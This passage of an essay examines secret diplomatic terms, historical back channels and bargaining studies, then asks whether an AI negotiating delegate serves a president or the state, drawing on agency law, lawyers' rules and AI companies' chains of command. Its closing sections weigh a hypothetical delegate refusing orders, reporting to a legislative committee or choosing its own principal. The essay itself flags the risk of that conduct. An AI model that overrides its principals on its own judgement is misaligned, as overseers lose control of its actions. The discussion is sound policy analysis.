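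Sagar's remedy is to tolerate some leaks, which he calls "bitter medicine". As Aftergood summarises it, a justified leak reveals an abuse of public authority, rests on clear and convincing evidence, poses no disproportionate threat to public safety, discloses as little as possible, and comes from someone who speaks openly. Sagar does allow anonymous leaks of gross wrongdoing. If A's president had followed the five conditions for secrecy, an aide who leaked the radar promise would reveal no abuse. If the president had illegally bypassed the legislature, the aide would have a much better case, though perhaps only after B's troops had left. Leaks may help when the rule fails, but they are a poor replacement for it because they depend on an aide who knows the secret and is willing to take the risk.

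### Who decides that there is an emergency?

The condition of real need seems to let the president judge whether the need is real. Mokrosinska's doubts about necessity apply to emergency laws too. In a post on the Blog of the APA, she cites legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who concludes that emergency powers that look limited are unlimited, because a government can say that an unforeseen crisis justifies suspending the limits.

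Sincere leaders can reason this way too. Mokrosinska's example is Poland, whose government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there. Polish leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia and believed that national security required them to help hide the prisons. A's president might be just as sincere about the radar station and just as likely to exaggerate the need for secrecy.

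If the committee must agree, the president cannot make the decision alone, and if the secrecy lapses after a year, the president has to argue for any extension. Neither requirement would stop a president who ignored the law, but ignoring it would be a clear violation. Pozen likewise argues that officials can secretly evade the duty to report to Congress, but that doing so makes them lawbreakers, whom Congress, the courts and the public are better able to punish if they are found out. In 1962 there was no comparable rule, so senators could not have charged Kennedy with an offence for the secrecy itself.

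### Is consent to an unknown term too thin?

Voting for a rule about confidential terms is very different from agreeing to close a radar station. In the earlier example of the union, suppose the members had voted to let their general secretary keep side letters confidential for six months, and the secretary then signed one agreeing to close the depot. It would be odd to tell the depot's workers that they had consented to the closure, especially if the depot had already closed by the time they read the letter.

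Pozen accepts a version of this objection against deep secrets. People can decide in advance how much openness to give up, and judge the results later, when the facts come out. But if they authorise actions they could neither anticipate nor ever check, they have given up governing themselves on those matters. Pozen compares this to voting to give up the right to vote.

One reply is that democratic consent usually doesn't cover specific decisions, since voters do not approve each tax or troop movement either. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence in this way, linking secrecy to the "content-independent character" of political authority, which Mokrosinska also relies on. But a decision can bind people who would never have agreed to it.

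A better reply is to make the consent more specific. The union's rule could allow confidential side letters about the timing of pay rises but not about job losses. A's law could let a president hide the withdrawal of equipment but not a transfer of territory, a promise to fight or a large payment. It could also exclude anything that A cannot reverse before the end date, since learning about an irreversible concession a year later is of little use. The president might then be barred from secretly agreeing to demolish the radar station but still be free to promise secretly to switch it off. B may well find that promise less attractive than demolition, so the rule will sometimes prevent a deal that both leaders want.

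### What the view asks of an AI delegate

These writers had human officials in mind, but their conditions can be turned fairly easily into instructions for an AI system. Before the talks begin, the delegate should ask the president which public rule allows a confidential term, who will see the term and when it will be made public. If the answers are satisfactory, the delegate can negotiate over the radar station in private and keep the promise secret from the public.

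The delegate should tell B at the start that the committee will read every term and that the text will become public on a set date. Otherwise B might give up something in return for permanent secrecy, which A cannot offer. Some counterparts will refuse these conditions. Khrushchev might not have welcomed a publication date, because he had kept the trade from Castro, although he had asked for the exchange publicly and tried to get the promise in writing.

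If the president decides halfway through the negotiation that the committee must not know about a term, the delegate should stop negotiating that term and explain why. It could still conclude a deal without the term, or one that the president is willing to publish. If the committee asks about a term it has a right to see, the delegate should answer fully. If a reporter asks, the delegate may refuse to discuss the terms but may not deny that a hidden one exists.

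If the delegate thinks the president has overstated the need for secrecy, it should tell the committee that too. The delegate may know, for example, that B's negotiators offered to accept an open deal. The committee could then ask the president why A had not taken the offer.

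## Whether secret talks settle conflicts better than open ones

The president's best excuse for hiding the radar promise is that A and B would not have settled in the open. The missile trade cannot prove this, because nobody knows how a public trade would have gone in 1962. Other back channels provide more evidence, and researchers have also measured how people bargain when those they answer to are watching. Nearly all of this evidence concerns secret talks, not the secret terms the president wants.

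### Four back channels

| Back channel | What they hid | From whom | What they agreed | What happened on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel and the PLO near Oslo, 1993 | The talks, and later a letter about Jerusalem | Both publics, most officials and the official negotiators | A published Declaration of Principles | The leaders announced the deal themselves, and opposition grew as they carried it out |
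| Britain and the IRA, until 1993 | The contacts | Parliament and the public | Nothing binding | Embarrassment for ministers, then an IRA ceasefire nine months later |
| Nixon and Thieu, 1972–73 | Written promises of military retaliation | Congress and the public | South Vietnam accepted the Paris peace agreement | The letters came out as South Vietnam fell, long after Congress had banned the retaliation |
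| The United States and Iran in Oman, 2012–13 | The talks | Congress, Israel and, at first, the other powers negotiating with Iran | Much of a published interim nuclear deal | Critics complained, but the deal held |

The Oslo channel opened while official talks, under way since 1991, were getting nowhere. Israel had agreed to those talks only if the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Palestinian leadership in exile, stayed out. *Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) describes how Israelis and PLO officials met secretly near Oslo from early 1993 and had a declaration ready by August. They published it, and Israel's parliament endorsed it by 61 votes to 50. Oslo, usually remembered for its secret talks, also involved a secret promise. Less than three weeks after the vote, the foreign minister, Shimon Peres, promised in a private letter to his Norwegian counterpart that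 Israel would preserve Palestinian institutions in East Jerusalem. Israelis learned of the letter in 1994.

British governments said they would not negotiate with the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, but British intelligence had been in occasional contact with its leaders since the 1970s through go-betweens in Derry. On 1 November 1993 the prime minister, John Major, told the House of Commons that talking to the IRA and to Gerry Adams, who led its political wing, Sinn Féin, "would turn my stomach". The *Observer* exposed the contacts four weeks later. The government and Sinn Féin then published different versions of the messages, and disagreed over whether the IRA had sent one asking for advice on how to end the conflict. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, went back to bombing in 1996 and stopped again in 1997. The parties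 reached the Good Friday Agreement in 1998. Every household in Northern Ireland received the text before 71 percent of voters there approved it.

In 1972 Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president, objected to a peace agreement that would leave North Vietnamese troops in his country. Richard Nixon threatened to sign without him, but promised him in a private letter "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the agreement. In a second letter, in January 1973, Nixon promised to respond "with full force". Thieu gave in, and the parties signed that month. Congress, which had not seen the letters, cut off money for American combat in Indochina from 15 August 1973. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, the United States did not retaliate. One of Thieu's former ministers released the letters in Washington on the day Saigon fell.

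American officials began meeting Iranians secretly in Oman in July 2012. In February 2013 a State Department spokeswoman denied that the two governments were holding such talks, which became serious after Iran elected a new president that June. Six powers, including the United States, were also negotiating with Iran openly. On 24 November 2013 they announced an interim deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for some relief from sanctions, and reporters revealed the Oman talks within hours. The full agreement followed in 2015, and Congress had two months to review it. Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018, but he objected mainly to its published terms.

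Exposure of the talks did little damage in Britain or over Iran. The promises to Thieu turned out much worse. They were central to the deal, and Congress, which would have had to fund them, had never agreed to them. Still, these four famous cases are weak evidence that hiding talks is safe and hiding terms is not, and the promises to Thieu had other problems. American voters were tired of the war, and the Watergate scandal was weakening Nixon. The White House also argued in 1975 that the letters went no further than Nixon's public warnings to North Vietnam. Congress might well have refused to bomb even if it had read the letters.

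*The Sound of Silence*, a dissertation on negotiations over American military bases abroad, argues that the main target of official secrecy is often a third-party state rather than a government's own people. The Oman channel partly fits, since Israel opposed the deal the talks were heading for. The need to keep something from a foreign government is a reason to keep it out of the newspapers, but not a reason to keep it from a security committee at home.

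### Why enemies start in secret

Wanis-St. John spent eight years studying Palestinian and Israeli negotiations and interviewed negotiators from both sides. He thinks back channels attract leaders because they reduce uncertainty about four things: how much entering talks will hurt them politically, what spoilers will do, what the other side would really accept, and whether talks will end in a failure they are blamed for. A government that has publicly demanded a ceasefire before it will negotiate looks weak if it drops the demand, but it can drop it in private without anyone noticing. Spoilers, who want to wreck a settlement, can act against it only once they know about it.

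Pruitt (2008) gives a similar account in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, and adds that secret contacts require few resources and do not require either side to recognise the other formally. This describes Oslo well. Recognition was one of the main things the PLO wanted from Israel, so Israel could not have opened public talks with the PLO without granting recognition at the start.

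The secret Oslo talks produced a deal and the official talks in Washington did not, although the conflict and the leaders were the same. Some of that difference probably came from who was negotiating. The PLO could commit the Palestinians, which the delegation in Washington mostly could not do. Back-channel negotiators also tend to be closer to the leaders, who give them more freedom. At the time, though, Israel could only have negotiated with the PLO in secret.

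All this supports a back channel between A and B at the start of their standoff. It gives the president less reason to keep the radar term secret, because these uncertainties are all greatest before a deal, and once B has signed, A knows what B will accept.

### Why later agreements get harder

Israel and the PLO kept using back channels after Oslo. Of the six major agreements they negotiated on the way to the Interim Agreement of September 1995, five involved both open and secret talks. Wanis-St. John argues that relying on secrecy for so long helped less and less and eventually did harm. Opponents who had missed the chance to disrupt the first deal watched for the next one. The leaders then faced what he calls an "implementation dilemma", because carrying out an agreement angered the people at home whom they had shut out of it, while failing to carry it out lost them the other side's trust.

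Some of the harm came from excluding people whose cooperation the deal needed. The Israeli army had no part in the Oslo talks, and Hassan Asfour, a Palestinian negotiator, said it took a harder line in the later talks on withdrawing from Gaza and Jericho. Another negotiator complained that understandings from the secret channel did not always reach the hundred or so people on each side working out the details. Uri Savir, who led the Israeli team, said secrecy had caused "a detachment from public opinion". Five weeks after the Interim Agreement, an Israeli opposed to the peace process murdered the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, as he was leaving a rally in support of peace. Several negotiators saw the rally as part of an effort that had come too late.

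After Rabin's murder, neither side thought it could reveal an even more secret draft. Yossi Beilin, an Israeli minister, and Mahmoud Abbas of the PLO had worked it out between September 1994 and October 1995. It was a framework for the issues that Oslo had postponed, such as borders and refugees. Beilin says he had told Peres about the draft but not Rabin. If that is right, Rabin never had the chance as prime minister to decide whether his government wanted the deal.

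Wanis-St. John's evidence shows that secrecy and failing public support went together, but not how much of the failure was due to secrecy. Every major agreement between Israel and the PLO up to 2006 involved a back channel, so he had no open agreement to compare them with. The step-by-step timetable also gave opponents years to organise, and suicide bombings and settlement building would have damaged an openly negotiated deal too. He claims only that secrecy partly explains the collapse. The Northern Ireland peace process also had a back channel, and its agreement has mostly lasted.

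The difference may lie in whether the parties built broad support between the first contact and the final deal. Pruitt warns that heavy use of back channels can produce flimsy agreements with too narrow a base of support, but thinks leaders can avoid this by taking time to assemble "a broad central coalition". The parties in Northern Ireland spent more than four years on this after the contacts became public. At Oslo, a few people settled the main ideas in eight months, and the leaders tried to build support afterwards. Wanis-St. John recommends using secrecy early and then less and less, while working harder in public to win people over, and carrying out agreements quickly once they are reached.

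Back channels also exclude people who are not spoilers. Corredor and Anderson (2024), in *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust*, argue that the secrecy and mistrust around such talks keep women and their interests out of them. Sa'eb Eraqat, who negotiated for the PLO in both kinds of talks, preferred a compromise he called "off-media" negotiation, where the public knows about the talks but reporters are not in the room. He thought Israel used the truly secret channels to seek concessions he had refused in the official ones.

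### Bargaining in front of an audience

Laboratory studies can hold the conflict constant and change only who is watching. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) had people bargain in a simulated market, where both sides could gain by trading concessions across several goods. Only some negotiators had to answer to a constituent. This accountability worsened the joint result when negotiators had no reason to expect a cooperative relationship afterwards, and improved it when they did. Negotiators who want to please their constituents seem to try harder at whatever they think will work, so they are tougher with a stranger and do more problem-solving with a future partner. A and B will certainly deal with each other again, but with armies on the border they may not expect to cooperate.

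O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, confirmed that people negotiating alone compete harder when they answer to constituents. Team members shared the pressure, and each felt little responsibility for the result. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment modelled on the game of chicken, in which both players lose badly if neither gives way. Time pressure made players less competitive only when they had no constituents to answer to. That favours privacy in a crisis such as the radar standoff, where the deadline is short and the whole country is watching, although the players had far less to lose than a president would.

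An AI delegate might not feel this pressure, because it has no job to protect. But the president does feel it, and could order the AI to sound tough if its messages were going to be published.

Economists explain why watched negotiators posture. Suppose, with invented figures, that A's legislature thinks the president's negotiator is as likely to be soft as loyal. A soft negotiator always offers B a concession. A loyal one offers it only when B would otherwise fight, which is half the time. If the legislature watches the talks and sees the offer, it should raise its estimate that the negotiator is soft from one half to two thirds:

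0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

In open talks, a loyal negotiator who cares about reputation may refuse a concession that its principal needs to make. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, builds a formal model of the choice between open and closed bargaining and checks its predictions against eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and a more recent one over opening meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers. Openness helps people hold their representatives to account, but it can also push the two sides into public positions that neither can abandon. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by Fingleton and Raith, finds that when principals can watch the bargaining, less able negotiators become more aggressive in order to look more skilled than they are.

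In Fingleton and Raith's model, the principals still see the final outcome when the talks are closed. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, a model of a negotiator who represents a constituency, the constituents must also approve the final agreement. So neither model supports a deal whose terms the constituency never sees. In the second model, openness even has an advantage. If constituents can end the talks after the other side rejects an offer, the other side is less likely to reject offers, and the constituents' negotiator can ask for more.

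The American central bank's interest-rate committee taped its meetings, and most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the bank soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared meetings before and after this discovery and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Hansen, McMahon and Prat later used software to sort the transcripts by topic. They found that newer members conformed more but also came better prepared and used more data, and the benefits of openness seemed to outweigh the loss.

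Committee members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years. A sealed record with an opening date might likewise make A's negotiators more cautious, and perhaps more careful. But the committee members were colleagues setting a policy together, and they did not have to persuade an enemy.

Studies of the EU's Council, where ministers from the member states pass laws, also reach different conclusions. Cross (2013), in *Striking a Pose*, found that governments took more extreme positions as the Council became more open. But Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, cite Hagemann and Franchino's argument that publishing voting records makes agreement more likely, because it shows where each government stands. These findings may be compatible, because publishing votes reveals what a government accepted in the end, while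 opening the debate also reveals every position it might want to abandon along the way.

### Whether voters punish secrecy or failure

Juhl and Hilpert tested whether people dislike a deal simply because governments negotiated it in secret. In July 2017 they described an invented agreement between the EU and Australia to 2,575 people in a German survey panel. Half read about a trade deal and half about an environmental one. Within each half, some were told nothing about the talks, some that the negotiators had put every proposal online immediately, and some that the public saw only the results, after the talks ended. The deal was the same in all three versions. Secrecy made people about 16 percentage points less likely to rate it positively. Compared with saying nothing about the talks, openness raised support for the trade deal by about 11 points but did not help the environmental deal,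 which three quarters of people already liked.

In the secret version of this experiment, the public could eventually read the whole deal, but people still rated it lower simply because they had not been able to follow the talks. The European Parliament may have reacted similarly in 2012, when it rejected an international agreement on counterfeit goods partly because governments had negotiated it in secret. American supporters of free trade have worried that the Senate might react the same way, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

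Once people know how a foreign operation turned out, their approval seems to depend more on whether it succeeded than on whether it was secret. In *Why So Secretive?* (2020), Myrick ran three experiments, each with 1,000 American adults. Participants read about a foreign crisis, such as a rebellion against a brutal dictator, in which the United States helped one side. Myrick varied whether the government told the public about the operation and asked participants to rate their approval from 1 to 7. She then told them whether the operation had succeeded and asked again.

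| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the result | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military force or weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Military force, with or without public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secrecy with no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Depending on the analysis, success mattered 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy. People minded secrecy most when experts had said it would make no difference to the operation. Myrick also expected them to mind it more when 80 percent of the public opposed the intervention, but found no evidence that they did. A leader could use these findings to justify hiding things and hoping for a good result.

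The two sets of experiments conflict less than they first seem to. Juhl and Hilpert asked about a deal before anyone knew whether it had worked, and Myrick also found that secrecy did more damage at that stage. That is also when a legislature has to vote on a deal or fund it. A president may need voters' support within weeks, even if they might forgive the secrecy years later.

Myrick also told her participants the result, so they could judge success for themselves. A hidden concession changes what people count as a success. Many Americans in 1962 thought Kennedy had won without conceding anything, and A's voters would think the same of their president. Leaders can shape these judgements by releasing only part of what they know. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports survey experiments in which statements by unnamed officials raised support for using military force, because people took the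 statements as a sign that force would work.

Covert military help to rebels also differs somewhat from a peace deal. Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, asked American adults directly about negotiations and varied the government's reason for secrecy. Respondents generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The president of A could truthfully cite both making agreement more likely and avoiding criticism at home, but would presumably announce only the first reason.

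### The talks nobody hears about

Historians are more likely to learn of secret talks that succeeded than of those that failed, because negotiators who made peace tend to write memoirs about it, while those who failed often have no reason to mention it. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments hold 100 secret negotiations and settle 20 of them. If historians eventually learn of nine in ten successes but only one in ten failures, they will know of 18 successes and 8 failures, and secret talks will seem to work 69 percent of the time. If governments hold another 100 negotiations openly and settle 30, all 70 failures will be public, and the success rate will be correctly recorded as 30 percent. Secret talks will then seem more than twice as effective as open ones, even though they settled fewer conflicts.

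Britain's dealings with the IRA show that the choice of starting date can mislead people about how quickly secret talks work. In July 1972 British ministers met IRA leaders secretly in London, but the ceasefire that had made the meeting possible collapsed within days. Secret contacts in the mid-1970s produced a longer truce but no settlement. If the count starts in 1990, the back channel seems to have led to peace in eight years, rather than the 26 it took from the 1972 meeting.

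Crises that ended openly get less attention because there is no hidden story to uncover. Writers who argue that great powers need secrecy to back down seldom mention the crisis of 1904, when a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for torpedo boats. Many people in Britain wanted war, but the two governments agreed to an international inquiry, and Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

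Some biases can make secret talks look less successful than they are. Governments often turn to a back channel after open talks have failed, so secret negotiators may get the hardest conflicts, and a low success rate would not mean that secrecy had hurt them. Scandals such as Iran-Contra are well known because they went wrong, while a secret deal that worked might still be secret. For example, a count of secret settlements made in 1965 would have left out the missile trade, which was not yet public.

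A fair test would need a list of crises chosen without regard to how they ended, including every attempt at secret talks, and governments are unlikely to provide one. Experiments avoid this selection problem, but their participants don't face the risk of war. The claim that secrecy helps enemies begin to talk is fairly believable because the case histories, laboratory studies and models agree on it. There is very little support for the claim that hiding an agreed term makes peace more likely, beyond the missile trade and the theory of win-sets.

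### Promises that other people have to keep

Nixon could write to Thieu without asking anybody, but after August 1973 he could not bomb North Vietnam without money from Congress. He made a similar mistake with North Vietnam. In February 1973 he wrote privately to its prime minister about American aid for rebuilding the country, suggesting $3.25 billion. The published peace agreement mentioned such help but gave no amount. Congress never provided the money, and later banned aid to Vietnam. Vietnam was still asking for the money in 1977, when the State Department released the letter.

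Kennedy's promise about the Jupiters was easier to keep. He commanded the Air Force, and Congress did not have to pass anything that mentioned Cuba. Turkey had to cooperate, but he could offer it other weapons in return. Peres's promise about Jerusalem was easier still, because it mainly required Israel's government to leave some institutions alone.

The radar promise resembles Kennedy's if the president can close the station with an order, and Nixon's if dismantling it needs a vote on next year's budget. In the second case, secrecy makes a refusal more likely, because legislators who do not know that B withdrew its army in return for the closure have no reason to pay for it and some reason to save the station. The president would then have to either break the promise or reveal it and ask them to honour a deal they had no part in.

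This also lowers the promise's value to B. In the earlier example, B wanted concessions worth 5, and the president offered a public pullback worth 3 and a secret closure worth 2. If there is only an even chance that the legislature will fund the closure, the package is worth 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 to B, so a well-informed B would refuse it. B would accept only if it did not know that the legislature had to vote, and then the president would be misleading B as well as A.

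An AI delegate can check for this before it offers anything. For each promise in the draft, it can identify who will have to act, who will have to pay and whether they know. If the legislature's budget committee would have to pay for the radar station and hasn't been told, the delegate should tell the president that keeping the promise from the committee puts the settlement at risk.

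## Whether the AI delegate serves the leader or the institution

The president might hear that warning and still order the delegate to tell the budget committee nothing. Whether the delegate should obey depends partly on whom it works for. The president has counted as the principal so far because the president gives the instructions. But the president acts for State A, which owns the radar station and may be bound by the promise to close it after this president has left office. Company lawyers and union officials similarly take orders from one person while working for a larger body, and the law has had to settle which of the two they serve.

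### What a human agent owes

The standard American summary of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. According to the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency begins when two people agree that one will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control". The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so its duties bind only humans. A government could still use those duties as a pattern for what it asks of an AI delegate.

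An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, stay within its authority and obey lawful instructions. That authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated, so an agent cannot act on its own theory of the principal's true interests. The duty of confidentiality covers what the agent learns on the job. A comment in the Restatement, quoted by the online teaching site Sophia, forbids agents to use such information for their own purposes "or for the benefit of another" unless the principal consents. An agent must also make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work, unless this would breach a superior duty to someone else.

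If the president is the principal, the delegate meets all four duties by obeying the radar order. It serves the president's aims, follows a lawful instruction and keeps the president's secret. It has also met its duty to inform, because the president already knows about the station.

If the state is the principal, the president is an agent too, and the same duties give a less certain answer. The delegate still may not tell a newspaper, because the secret belongs to the state. But telling the security committee might not count as disclosure to an outsider, since the committee is part of the state. The delegate also now owes the duty to inform to the state. It can inform the state only by telling the people who act for it, so it has to know which of them have a right to the information.

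The Restatement defines a subagent as someone an agent appoints to do part of the agent's job. A subagent owes duties to both the agent and the agent's principal. The delegate usually serves the state by following the president, whom A has authorised to run its foreign policy. Its duties to the president and to the state conflict only when the president exceeds that authority or uses it for private ends.

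Who pays the negotiator can also matter. *Relationships of Trust* (2015) notes that the Restatement treats all employees as agents of their employer. By that rule, an envoy from A's foreign ministry is the state's agent even while taking orders from the president, but an old friend whom the president sends may not be. Robert Kennedy was attorney general as well as the president's brother, but he was hardly acting as an agent of the United States when he handed back Khrushchev's letter to protect his own career. An AI delegate that the foreign ministry buys and the president's office operates looks more like the envoy than the friend.

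### When the client is the organisation

Lawyers have a more detailed rule. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct, which most American states have adopted with changes. Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer who works for an organisation represents the organisation itself, although the lawyer normally takes instructions from its officers. Suppose a chief executive tells the company's lawyer to hide a side promise to a supplier from the board. The rule takes the lawyer through several steps:

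1. The lawyer asks whether the matter is serious enough. The duty to act arises if the lawyer knows that someone is violating a legal obligation to the company, or breaking a law in a way that could make the company responsible, and substantial injury to the company is likely.
2. If so, the lawyer must do what the company's best interest reasonably requires. This normally means reporting to a higher authority in the company and, if the matter warrants it, to the highest one, which is usually the board.
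3. If the board insists on a clear violation of law or fails to deal with it in time, the lawyer may tell outsiders. The lawyer must reasonably believe that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, and may reveal only what is necessary to prevent it. A lawyer whom the company hired to investigate or defend against the alleged violation may not use this permission.
4. A lawyer who is fired for taking these steps, or who withdraws because of them, must make sure that the highest authority finds out.

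The American Bar Association added the permission to report outside the organization in 2003, after Enron and other corporate scandals. The rule allows lawyers to disclose in this situation but does not require them to.

In ordinary cases the lawyer keeps quiet. Under the official comments on the rule, lawyers should accept officers' policy decisions even when they doubt those decisions are wise. A lawyer may not give the company's confidences to shareholders just because they own the company. Lawyers must also explain whom they represent when an officer's interests conflict with the company's, so that the officer does not confide in them by mistake. An AI delegate could easily do the same by telling the president before the talks that it represents the state.

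If A has no law requiring the president to report foreign commitments, the radar order is probably a policy decision that the lawyer would have to accept. If A has such a law, the order violates it, and the lawyer must then decide whether the violation is likely to injure A substantially. It could if B later used the secret to blackmail A, or if A's legislature refused to fund the closure and A broke its promise.

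The lawyer would then have to report upward, but while a company's chief executive has a board above them, A's president may have nobody. According to the comments, the client is harder to identify in government, where it may be one agency, a whole branch such as the executive, or the government as a whole. A delegate that works for the executive branch has no one to go to after the president, but one that works for the whole government could go to the security committee. The comments also suggest that because government lawyers handle public business, they may need a different balance between keeping confidences and preventing wrongdoing, but do not specify that balance.

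### A side agreement the members never saw

In *Merk v. Jewel Food Stores* (1991), a US federal appeals court refused to enforce a secret agreement between a company and a union because the union's members had ratified their contract without knowing about it. Jewel, a supermarket chain in the Chicago area, had negotiated the contract with the union in the early 1980s. The negotiators also agreed privately that Jewel could reopen the pay terms if a low-price competitor entered the market, and the union did not tell its members. Jewel later cut their pay, and workers sued.

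Jewel lost even though it had bargained with the union's authorised negotiators. A rule like this gives an employer good reason to make sure that the members see every term. But international law would often let B hold A to the radar promise, so B has little reason to ask whom the president has told.

Members can also sue a union that misleads them. American unions owe the workers they represent a duty of fair representation, which forbids acting in bad faith. Federal law does not generally give members a right to vote on contracts, but many unions' own rules do. Courts can treat deliberately deceiving members before a vote as bad faith, but the members usually have to show that the deception harmed them. In the earlier depot example, the secret changed the result of the vote, yet the workers there might still recover nothing if the employer would have closed the depot anyway.

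So the law gives a union's members some protection against a hidden term, even though the negotiator took orders from the union's officers, mainly by making the term worthless or the union liable. It does not require the officers' assistants to reveal the term. An AI system that drafted the depot letter would be more like an assistant than a general secretary.

### OpenAI's chain of command

AI companies have their own rules about whose instructions count. OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining "faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers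 direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

The ranks in the table come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the updated spec with an older one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The last column applies the ranks to the radar case, assuming that a government office sets up the delegate and the president then uses it.

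| Rank | Where the instructions come from | Radar case |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's fixed rules | OpenAI's bans, which neither the office nor the president can lift |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or its own messages | Rules for a particular product or type of user |
| Developer | The customer who builds the application | The government office |
| User | The person giving the model its task | The president |
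| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override | Tone and format |
| No authority | Quoted text, attachments and the output of tools | B's offers, and a letter from the security committee that the president pastes in |

The delegate gives the committee's letter no more authority than a message from the other side. This rule is sensible because it stops a counterpart from controlling the delegate by planting instructions in an offer. But it also means the committee has no authority over the delegate unless the office or the president gives it some. Voters have even less standing because they do not send the model messages.

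The October 2025 version of the Spec gives the constituency some weight, because the model should consider the likely preferences of third parties when it interprets an unclear instruction. That would help if the president had said only "be discreet", but the order to keep the legislature out is clear. The model may object, as a conscientious employee would, but should then respect the user's decision. It may not take on goals of its own, such as enforcing the law or morality, so it would not report the president on its own initiative. However, the Spec also tells models to comply with applicable law, which gives the delegate a reason to refuse the order if A's law requires a report to the committee.

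The same version commits OpenAI to preventing uses of its models that erode "participation in civic processes", and Mowshowitz found this group of commitments unchanged in 2026. A legislator could argue that a hidden treaty term does that. But this is a company's promise about how it runs its business, and OpenAI would decide whether it covered the president's use of the model.

The October 2026 version adds care as one of its five values, which Newsroom America describes as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. That may make a model more likely to raise the legislature's interests with the president, but it does not let the legislature give the model instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly ranks the company, the businesses that deploy the model and the users, while telling the model to care about other people too. The companies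 wrote these rankings for businesses and their customers, where the person typing is usually the one the model should serve.

### Loyal to whom?

Recent legal writing on AI agents has mostly been about how to make them loyal to a principal. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt applies agency law and the economics of delegation to agents that know more than their users and act faster than anyone can supervise. Kolt warns that traditional remedies such as incentives and monitoring may not work well on them. Liu's benchmark is also about loyalty to the principal and leaves out the constituency.

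*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) addresses a problem closer to the president's order. It warns about "AI henchmen", agents that would loyally break the law for their principals, especially in government. Leaders who want to act illegally have usually needed human officials, some of whom refuse or resign. If AI agents replace those officials and obey every order, that check disappears. The paper proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions. Such a delegate would have to decide whether A's law required the president to tell the committee, rather than whether it really served the president or the people. The legal question is often easier, though lawyers for a president and a legislature can disagree about that too.

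A government could instead have the delegate answer to both the president and the committee. If each can veto any instruction, the talks may stall whenever the two disagree, and B can exploit the delay. If the committee can overrule the president on everything, it ends up doing the foreign ministry's job. It would work better to give them authority over different decisions. The president could decide what A offers, and the committee could have final authority over whether it may read the resulting deal.

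### The order under three readings

The president's order can be read as coming from the president as a private person, from the office of president, or from the state. The table shows what the delegate should do on each reading.

| Whom the delegate serves | No law requires a report | A law requires a report to the committee | A new president asks for the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president personally | Keep the secret | Refuse to help break the law, but tell nobody | Refuse, unless the former president agrees |
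| The office of president | Keep the secret | Refuse, and record the objection in the office's files | Hand it over |
| The state | Object if the secret seems harmful, then keep it | Warn the president, then answer the committee fully | Hand it over |

Where no law requires a report, the delegate keeps the terms secret on every reading of who its principal is. Calling the state the principal therefore helps the legislature less than it seems to, because the delegate still needs a rule for who in the state may know the terms. The delegate may not tell the voters on any of these readings either.

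The readings differ more once the president leaves office. If Robert Kennedy negotiated the missile trade for the office of the president, Lyndon Johnson was entitled to know about it when he took over. A delegate serving John Kennedy personally would have kept it from Johnson. The personal reading is the hardest to defend, because a new president who doesn't know about the radar promise could break it by accident and restart the standoff.

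### A delegate that chooses its own principal

Critics of the institutional reading fear that it makes an AI system harder to control. If a delegate can decide that its true principal is the state, it can also decide that the president has misunderstood the state's interests, and it can then question almost any order.

Even a delegate with good judgement would often resist proper orders, because most orders to keep something confidential are proper. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders give 1,000 such orders and 20 of them exceed the leader's authority. A delegate that judges each order correctly 95 percent of the time will resist 19 of the 20 improper orders. It will also resist 49 of the 980 proper ones, so 72 percent of the orders it resists will be proper. If it refuses openly, the president can argue with it or use another negotiator, but if it tells the committee, nobody can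 take the information back.

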